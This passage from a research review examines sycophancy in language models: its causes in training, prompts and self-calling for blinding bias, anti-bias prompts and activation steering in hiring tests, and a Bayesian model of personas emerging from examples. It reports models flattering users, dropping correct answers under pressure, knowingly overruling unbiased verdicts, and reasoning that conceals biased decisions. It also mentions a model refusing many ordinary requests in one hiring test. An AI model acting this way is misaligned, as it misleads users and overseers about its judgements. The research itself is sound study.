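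Training may separate the two behaviours more reliably than prompting does. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to revise their beliefs as probability theory requires, which reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for, among other things, resisting pressure and staying faithful to the context, and sycophancy fell in all five.

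### Training on human approval

In the rival account, sycophancy comes from human raters' preference for agreeable replies, which earlier research found even after controlling for truthfulness. The preference reaches the language model through a reward model that predicts the ratings, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this makes the language model more sycophantic. Shapira is also the first author of the updating paper.

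Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the model's replies agree with it before preference training. For light training of strength β, the change in that share is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Preference training therefore increases sycophancy when agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than corrections. It has almost no effect on a model that already corrects the belief nearly every time, because p is then close to zero. This rule can fail under stronger training, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards may outweigh the other replies.

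To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the correcting replies scored higher on most prompts.

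### Where in training sycophancy arises

Sycophancy should jump when preference training begins if approval is its main source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The table shows their results averaged over the three models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

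| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers under rebuttal | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Social sycophancy rose most with instruction tuning. The high rate of abandoned answers after pretraining is consistent with the updating account, since nobody had yet trained these models for approval. It may also reflect unstable answers from models that often produced malformed text.

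Human approval may still have contributed to the sycophancy in this study. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from stronger models that had already gone through preference training, so raters may have influenced it indirectly. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families.

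*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, where preference training raised the rate of abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. On the rebuttal test used by Yang and colleagues, the same training stage raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test includes rebuttals with arguments and citations, while the first test relied on short challenges such as "Are you sure?" When models already give in to strong rebuttals, the rate has less room to rise.

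Yet the larger effect came from the choice of models used to generate the replies. For about half of the data, OLMo 3's developers used replies from Qwen3-32B as the preferred ones and replies from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic when challenged, and OLMo 3 acquired this tendency from the contrast between the two, even though preferred and rejected replies agreed with the user about equally often (5.9% and 6.4% of the time). When the experimenters swapped the labels, the rate of sycophancy fell to 0.6%. Preference training can thus produce sycophancy without any human having rewarded it. In Tülu 3, however, the developers' own preference stage lowered the rate slightly.

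### What each account explains badly

The approval account does not easily explain why textbooks and tools, which cannot approve of anything, influence models, or why some models follow a professor against the user. Its defenders could reply that raters also like answers that follow authoritative sources, so the same training would produce deference to sources. But with that addition, the account makes the same predictions as the updating account.

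The updating account does not easily explain why models give in to pressure that carries no evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tried messages such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Llama gave in to these 57.7% of the time and Qwen 73.6%, at least as often as to the suggestions and doubts used to select the weights. The models may have taken the wish as an instruction about which letter to return, but that would not be updating on evidence either. In experiments by Huang, Fu and Ren, requests for reassurance made models side with users, and those requests also carry no evidence.

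The updating account also applies only to factual claims. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or social sycophancy, and Qwen's feedback became somewhat more positive. Many of the results on turning statements into questions are based on debatable topics and scores that include flattery, so excessive updating may explain only part of them.

A study of personal advice poses difficulties for both accounts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without added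 context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from the conversations, raised the rate by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations had smaller effects on the first three models (12, 2 and 4 points), but raised the rate by 25 points in Llama 4 Scout, where the memory profile had no significant effect.

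The profiles described the user but contained little information about who was right in a conflict from someone else's life. How accurately a model could describe the student's personality had no significant effect on its agreement either. In political explanations, however, replies moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

Even unrelated conversations generated by a model raised agreement in the advice test by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. These conversations contained nothing about the student or the conflict, so they gave the models no relevant claim to update on and no sign of what the user would approve of. For the memory profiles, Jain and colleagues suggest another cause. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and this instruction may have influenced agreement more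 than the facts about the user did. They did not test the instruction without a profile, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

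## Hiding information versus asking the model to ignore it

To obey an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, a model has to work out what it would have answered without that opinion. People find this hard. In research on hindsight bias, people who know an outcome misjudge what they would have predicted without knowing it, even when experimenters ask them to correct for the bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether language models can do it. An experimenter can check a model's answer, unlike a person's, by deleting the information from the prompt and running the same model again.

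### Distance from the blind answer

The first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". Templates kept all other wording identical, which fixed a problem in an older dataset where the descriptions varied along with race and gender. For example, the older dataset called 60-year-old military recruits "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on the group.

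For decision i and group g, let r(i, g) be the log-odds of "yes" over "no", measured in units called logits, and let b(i) be the same quantity for the blind version. The distance of an answer from the blind one is

| r(i, g) − b(i) |

The table gives the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and for GPT-4.1.

| Added to the scenario | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
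| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what the model would have decided "if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy of the scenario, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every addition moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. The three instructions reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all three. Both results are possible because an instruction can shift the answers for every group together. For example, raising every answer by five logits would add up to five to the distance from the blind answers without changing the differences between groups. Several of the instructions did something like this by making "yes" more likely overall. Differences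 in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction and women by 1.95 when it had to estimate its blind decision.

A distance of 9.24 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000, but even a shift that large may not change the decision. A model that moves from 98% to 99.999% "yes" still answers "yes". But Christian and Mazor found that the "if you didn't know" question raised the chance of "yes" particularly where the blind answer was "no", so some decisions probably did change.

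The experiment also lacks a matched control prompt, because the blind answers seem to come from prompts without any of these instructions. With Qwen, the experimenters wrote the opening of the reply, and it differed between instructions. Adding "do not discriminate" to a scenario that already omits race and gender would show how much of the distance is unrelated to race or gender.

The redacted copy raises the same problem. The user presented the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. The experimenters inserted a correct redaction as the model's reply, and the user then asked the model to decide from the redacted text alone, as if it had never seen the original. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but the answers were still far from the blind ones, with GPT-4.1 leaning towards "yes" and Qwen towards "no".

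The most likely reason is that the original was still in the context, as it is in one-step reframing. But the final request was also long, mentioned race and gender again, and came at the end of a conversation rather than as a single question. Any of these could have shifted the answers. The result shows that adding a clean copy does not reproduce a blind answer, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from race and gender.

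### Calling a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives the full scenario, an instruction such as the one to ignore race and gender, and a description of the tool.
2. It writes a new prompt that leaves out race and gender, and sends it through the tool.
3. A copy with an empty context answers the new prompt.
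4. The copy's answer enters the original context as text, and the original model makes the final decision, which may differ from the copy's.

Race and gender cannot affect the third step if the new prompt omits them, but the models often failed to ensure this. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% of the time. When told "do not discriminate", they hardly used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these calls, but 33% of its calls under the "ignore" instruction still contained "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's.

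To study the last step separately, the experimenters supplied a correct redaction themselves. They measured the model's final answer once after a "yes" from the copy and once after a "no", and combined the two using q, the blind model's probability of "yes":

P(yes) = q · P(yes | copy answers yes) + (1 − q) · P(yes | copy answers no)

A model that always adopted the copy's answer would have P(yes) = q, and so a distance of zero. Both models came close enough to this that their distances were smaller than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. The experiment shows that these models mostly adopt a blind answer once they have one. Getting them to write a properly blind prompt is a separate problem, which Christian and Mazor leave to later work.

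### Disputes between the user and someone else

The second experiment applied the same method to sycophancy. It used 60 disputes, such as one between a roommate who washes up at once and one who leaves the dishes to soak. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts in full. The prompts for each dispute differed only in which account was labeled "my side" and which "their side", and in which account came first, which gives 240 prompts in total. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

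The score is the model's support for a position when it belongs to the user, minus its support for the same position when it belongs to the other party. A model whose support depended only on the content would score zero. Qwen scored 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1 scored 9.34. Each swap moves the label from one side to the other, so the score counts the label's influence twice. It also can't distinguish siding with the user from preferring the word "You" over "Them".

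Instructions barely helped Qwen, which still scored above 11 under all of them. GPT-4.1's score fell substantially, to between 2.5 and 6.6, when it was asked to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it did not know. But the instruction "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor" took the score to −5.94, so the model now sided against users because they were users. Such an instruction specifies the direction of the correction but not the amount, and the right amount depends on how strongly the model leans in each dispute. In a minority of disputes, GPT-4.1 already leaned against the user without any instruction, and pushing it further away from the user makes that bias worse.

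For the blinded copy, the experimenters replaced the labels with random letters, as in "Person D's side". Both models again mostly adopted the copy's verdict, but they overruled it more often when it did not favour the user. Qwen did so 11% of the time in those cases and 6% when the verdict favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 24% and 17%. Some sycophancy therefore remained under every instruction, though much less than without the copy.

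Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased verdict and overruled it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of five to seven percentage points. The labels "my side" and "their side" are still in the model's context when it makes its final decision, and they may influence the answer as they did before, with the copy's verdict as just one more piece of text to weigh against them. The uneven overruling shows that self-calling does not fully blind the final decision. A developer who wants a fully blind decision can pass on the copy's verdict directly, as two-step reframing does with the answer to a rewritten question.

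### Does blinding win by definition?

Christian and Mazor treat the blind answer as the fair one, so a blinded model gets a perfect score, a distance of zero, even if it refuses every loan application. Their measure therefore cannot show that blinding leads to better decisions, but it can show that the instructions failed at their stated task, because an instructed model could have given the same answers as a blinded one.

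Equal treatment of groups and correctness are both standards that do not depend on the blind answer. The redacted copy beside the original succeeded by the first. To test correctness, Weston and Sukhbaatar gave LLaMA-2-70B-chat arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. The model solved 51.7% of them, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve its performance. It solved 61.3% when it answered from its own extract of the problem, the method used in their trivia experiment. In the trivia experiment, the instruction to answer without bias was least effective when the user named a wrong answer. Accuracy was then 38%, less than half the level for questions without an opinion. Removing information therefore had a real advantage on questions with fixed answers, at least in a model from 2023.

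Researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events often instruct it to use only what it could have known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this practice with nine models and more than 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the events happened before the models' earliest training cutoff, and the others happened after the latest. The score was the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. If the models could disregard what they knew, they would have scored the same on both sets. An instruction to use nothing later than 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap in scores.

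The later questions may have been harder, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Questions from the last months of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two scored similarly on events neither could know about. In the models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. A developer cannot hide this knowledge from a model by editing the prompt, because it is stored in the weights.

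A model can thus comply on the surface while the information still affects its answer. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), however, found better compliance in some models. It had models play characters who could not hear or understand some of the speech in a scene. Eleven open-weight models used the forbidden content in most replies, but most of the six proprietary models kept it out while still using what the character did know. Leaving a secret out of a reply is easier than making a judgement that the secret has not influenced, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every current model follows such instructions as poorly as Qwen2.5-7B.

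### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring tests

Earlier research had found that a plain instruction against discrimination could nearly eliminate race and gender bias in simple hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) confirmed this, then made the tests more realistic. The models read real résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias statements, from a reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

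In the simple version, four open models had gaps of less than 2 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's text mentioned diversity, but removing that language made little difference.

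The gap disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned briefly before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A prompt that passes a simple test can therefore fail once the developer adds ordinary details about the job. All the prompts contained an anti-bias statement, so the experiment does not show how large the gaps would have been without one, and the statements may still have had some effect.

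Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it invited "Tamika Williams" to an interview, citing 20 years of experience, but rejected "Todd Baker" for lacking modern technical skills.

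Their alternative was to edit the open models' internal activations, a form of activation steering. Activations are long lists of numbers, so a contrast such as male versus female can correspond to a direction in the space they define. The researchers estimated each direction u from the difference between a model's average activations on texts about the two groups. They also computed b, the midpoint between the groups along that direction. While the model runs, each activation v is replaced by

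v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The edit sets that component to the midpoint and leaves the rest of v alone, for race and gender in turn, at every layer and every token. The name stays in the prompt, but the model can no longer use this part of its representation to tell the groups apart. All gaps fell below 2.5 points, and most below 1.

The edit had side effects in some models. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two of the four models but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. That model's overall interview rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic tests. The gaps between groups were at most 12 points, so raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would not explain the whole 13.5-point rise. The edit probably changed decisions for other reasons too. As with the instructions in the loan and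 scholarship decisions, a smaller gap between groups does not guarantee that individual decisions stay the same.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared telling models to ignore a candidate's name and gender with hiding the name. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender entirely reduced this gap by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced it by 0.135 points.

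That second result was guaranteed, because without the name the two prompts are identical. The more informative result is that deleting the name did not change the scores in general. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave it out of this comparison. Blinding also does not remove chance differences. Even at the setting meant to make outputs repeatable, 17% of the identical pairs received different scores.

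The instruction was tested in only one wording, but other kinds of prompt have also had inconsistent effects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older or smaller models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave higher estimates to the male versions of the résumés, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models up to GPT-4, adding a statement about diversity and fairness, a request for reasons, or both to the prompt. Neither addition consistently reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

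The direction of the bias varies, which is a difficulty for all such prompts. The models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues were more likely to hire women but mostly recommended lower pay for them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. To compensate for its bias, a model needs information about the direction and size of that bias on the question at hand, which deleting the name makes unnecessary.

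### Proxies in anonymised résumés

Deleting a name only works if nothing else in the text conveys the same information. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in Singapore with 100 résumés that contained no names. They added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, such as Mandarin and Hokkien, mosque volunteering, or building custom PCs. The qualifications stayed the same across all 4,000 variants.

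Models identified ethnicity and gender from these details alone, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. F1 combines precision and completeness, and its maximum is 1. The models inferred ethnicity from languages, and removing these lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.97 to 0.13. They inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

The same details affected the outcomes. When 18 models compared each variant with a version of the résumé that had no such section, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Variants suggesting a Chinese man usually ranked highest, and those suggesting Indian or Malay candidates lowest. Asking for a short rationale raised the average difference to 7.2 points, although the difference shrank for some models. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, so real résumés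 may reveal less. Tan and colleagues present the figures as a measure of vulnerability, not of how much discrimination occurs in practice.

College affiliations seem to cause the same problem as stereotyped hobbies. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The activation edit reduced this bias too, even though the researchers had derived it from texts that did not involve colleges. Its main advantage over redaction is that nobody has to list the proxies in advance.

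Ordinary descriptions can also act as proxies. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the name line from gender-coded wording such as "technical lead" or "people manager". The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name line did so in only four. Removing the names would therefore have left much of the gap in salary estimates. Even heavy redaction may fail where a model has memorised the facts. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked economic and financial texts to test whether models could forecast without recalling what had happened, and found that the models reconstructed the missing names and dates from very little context.

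A developer could delete more, but many proxies are also evidence of suitability for the job. "Technical lead" describes work experience, and a robotics club may indicate a relevant interest. Tan and colleagues left out advertisements that required a particular language so that they could treat languages as irrelevant, but an employer who needs a Tamil speaker cannot do that. Job relevance may not explain their results, however. When the stated language was the only difference and no job required a particular language, the version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models tested.

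### When a fair decision needs the information

Sometimes the hidden fact should affect the decision, and blinding prevents that. Christian and Mazor left Native Americans out of their race categories partly because two of the scenarios concern immigration or travel to the United States, where a treaty gives Native Americans legal options that other applicants lack. A blinded model could not account for those options. Christian and Mazor also removed age from the older dataset because they could not separate unfair age discrimination from legitimate or even legally required distinctions, such as the upper age limit for joining the army.

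Hiding a fact can also leave its effects visible but unexplained. Suppose a résumé has a two-year gap because of maternity leave. Deleting the mention of the leave hides the applicant's gender, but the gap remains and may count against her more without an explanation. An instruction has an advantage because it can tell the model to consider the leave only as an explanation for the gap. The experiments on ignoring information give little reason to expect a model to follow this precisely, though none of them tested this kind of instruction.

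Self-calling could in principle handle such cases, since a model can choose which facts to pass to its copy. Christian and Mazor propose training models to choose those facts well. In the disputes, Qwen almost never used the tool unprompted, and when the models did call a copy, they often gave it too little information to judge the case.

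## A Bayesian model of instructions and accumulating examples

In the blinding experiments, the instruction to ignore a fact and the fact itself were both text in the same context. Predicting which of two such influences will prevail requires a common scale, and Bayesian models of in-context learning provide one. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. On the Bayesian view, pretraining gives the model many latent concepts, such as tasks, styles and personas, and the prompt makes some of them more probable than others. Researchers infer these probabilities from the model's outputs and call them its beliefs, without implying that the model is aware.

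### Prior odds and evidence

Let c be a persona, for instance a narcissist, let c′ be every alternative to it, and let x be the context. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [ p(c) / p(c′) ] · [ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the model's odds that the writer is a narcissist before it reads the context. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the text would be if a narcissist had written it than if anyone else had. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 81, and each reply in the prompt is three times as probable from a narcissist as from anyone else. Two such replies raise the odds to 1 to 9, and four make them even.

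Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each influence adds its own amount to the log-odds L. The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^−L), an S-shaped curve that is steep near 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

### The belief-dynamics equation

On this basis, Bigelow and colleagues built a formula that combines two ways of bringing out a persona: putting examples of its answers in the prompt, and activation steering. They released the work in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

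For the examples, they assume that a concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that does not match it. All the answers in their main experiments matched the persona, so the evidence for it should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. But earlier work had found that language models gain less from each further example, following a power law. In their model, the nth example therefore contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), which sums to γN^(1−α) over N examples.

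For steering, they estimate a direction for the persona from average activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, and assume that the log-odds rise steadily along it. Adding m times this direction to the activations then adds a·m to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. The full equation is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of examples in the prompt that match the persona |
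| m | Steering strength, negative when steering away from the persona |
| a | Effect of one unit of steering on the log-odds |
| b | Log prior odds, the model's leaning with no examples and no steering |
| γ | Weight of the evidence from examples |
| α | How quickly further examples lose value (with α = 0, all count equally) |

The persona becomes more probable than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

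N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

This crossover exists only if a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model favours the persona from the start.

### Delaying a persona or discounting the evidence for it

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms differ. Let b = −4, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at (4/1)² = 16 examples. A fixed offset of −2 lowers the starting point to −6 and moves the crossover to (6/1)² = 36 examples. Halving γ instead keeps the starting point at −4 and moves the crossover to (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. The table gives the resulting probability of the persona.

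| Examples | No intervention | Offset of −2 | γ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 73% |

The offset works immediately and gives better protection up to 16 examples. After that, halving γ gives better protection, by a growing margin. An offset delays the crossover without changing how fast the evidence accumulates, while a discount slows the accumulation. With enough examples, the crossover still happens under either one, unless the discount reduces γ to zero.

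The starting point also affects which intervention postpones the crossover further. With this α, halving γ always multiplies N* by four. The offset of −2 multiplies it by nine if b is −1, but only by about 1.6 if b is −8. A fixed offset therefore makes the largest relative difference when the model starts with only a weak tendency against the behaviour.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets described harmful personas (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic), and the other two described a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained 0 to 128 questions with the persona's answers. They measured the probability that the model would answer the next question as the persona would, and repeated this at many steering strengths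 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and dataset, then predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities in Llama and Qwen, and 0.97 in Gemma. Predicting the crossover is a harder test, because much of the data lies on a plateau near 100%, where a good fit is easy. For the crossover, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

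These results support the claim that steering and examples add up in log-odds. They do not show that the equation can predict behaviour for a new persona or model, since each combination of persona and model needs its own fit. The fits also use averages over 100 random prompts, so the equation describes typical behaviour and could be well off for a single conversation.

The equation worked as well on Llama-3.1-70B as on smaller models, with a correlation of 0.98, although Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. Even there, however, the equation only contrasts the scrambled labels with the normal ones. For traits that the models already favoured, the correlation fell to 0.87. Very strong steering broke the pattern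 and pushed the answers towards 50%. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

A larger gap is that Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixed examples. The derivation does cover this case, and if k examples match the persona and j match the alternative, the evidence term becomes γN^(−α)(k − j). With the invented numbers above, 100 matching examples contribute 10 to the log-odds, but 60 matching and 40 opposing ones contribute only 2, which leaves the persona at 12%. If this is right, examples of the desired behaviour cancel examples of the undesired one, which no fixed offset does.

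### An earlier law and its rivals

The idea of fitting Bayes' theorem to such learning curves is older. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law for the probability that a model gives to the next example after it has seen n examples of the same task. With one task that fits the examples (+) and one that does not (−), the law is

p(next example) = [ ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn) ]

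Here ρ is the prior probability of each task, P is the probability that each task assigns to an example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The log-odds between the tasks are log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·log(P₊/P₋), which is again an offset plus accumulating evidence, but here the evidence grows in proportion to n. Under this law, the numbers in the worked example would put the crossover at 4 examples. The offset would move it to 6, and the halved weight would move it to 8. How far an offset moves the crossover therefore depends heavily on α.

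Arora and colleagues fitted the law to the first 5% of each learning curve from small models trained on artificial text, and it predicted the rest more accurately than three rival formulas. It had no such advantage on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error there was 0.163 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve that makes no Bayesian assumptions. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The same caution applies to the belief-dynamics equation, because many processes produce S-shaped curves.

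They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back, which matters for safety training that has to withstand many harmful examples. In this model, training appears to have acted much like an offset. That may not be true in general, because preference training in the small models also changed the probabilities they assigned to examples of each task.

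### Is a system prompt an offset?

Bigelow and colleagues model activation steering as a shift in the offset b, but they did not vary a system prompt, so treating an instruction the same way is an inference. Their framework groups instructions with examples, as text that supplies evidence. But evidence that appears once adds a constant to the log-odds, just as a change in the prior would. An instruction would then act like a shift in b, provided that its contribution does not depend on the text that follows.

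Some theoretical work makes this assumption explicitly. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers prompts that repeat the same instruction i beside every example, and gives the probability of the prompt under a task t as

p(prompt | t) = p(i | t) · p(x₁, y₁ | t) · … · p(x_N, y_N | t) · p(query | t)

Each example contributes its own factor, while the instruction contributes only one, however often it is repeated, because the copies reflect a single choice by whoever wrote the prompt. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) likewise treats an instruction as a draw from a distribution that depends on the task. These modelling assumptions show that the offset reading is coherent, but they are not evidence that real models conform to it.

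An instruction that changed how the model interprets later text would refute this reading. Suppose an experimenter wrote in the system prompt that the assistant's earlier replies were lines from a play. If the model took this into account, each reply would become weaker evidence about its own persona, so γ would fall while b stayed the same. The experimenter could distinguish a change in γ from a change in b by measuring the log-odds with and without the instruction at several values of N. In the worked example, the offset produces a gap of 2 at every N, while halving the weight produces a gap of 1 at four examples and 4 at sixty-four. A gap that shrank with length would also count against a fixed offset. It could arise because the model attends less to the prompt, which would fit the finding in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) that extra attention to a system prompt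 improved adherence in long outputs.

In the closest existing experiment, *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), 13 models received a user instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 scripted assistant turns that showed a different pattern. Across 16 instructions, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% in one model to 99% in another, and standard measures of capability hardly predicted it. A model could average near 99% because the instruction adds a large offset or because the examples carry little weight. The average can't distinguish these explanations, but the way the rate changes over the 50 turns could.

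Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, report a result that seems to contradict simple addition. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray…". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. When they inserted an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the instruction and the task, "mouse" became the preferred completion again, although inserted sentences had little effect without a preceding instruction.

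If the effects of an instruction and a later sentence added up, the sentence should shift the log-odds by the same amount with or without the instruction. But Goworek and Dubossarsky report probabilities, and without the instruction the probability of "letter" was already close to zero. A large drop in log-odds would barely change that probability, but it would visibly lower the 59% seen with the instruction. The experiment shows that one later sentence can overturn an instruction in this model. Establishing that the two interact would require comparing log-odds.

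### How many examples an instruction is worth

In the worked example, the offset moves the crossover from 16 to 36, so at that point it is worth 20 examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) formalize this kind of equivalence for task descriptions in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*. They treat a description as a prior with a specificity (how little it leaves open about the task) and a reliability (the probability that it concerns the right task). They define its value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce prediction error by the same amount.

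This value was calculated for an ideal Bayesian predictor that has to infer five unknown numbers and gets a guess at them from the description.

| Description | Value before any demonstrations | Value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and certain to be relevant | 106 | 103 |
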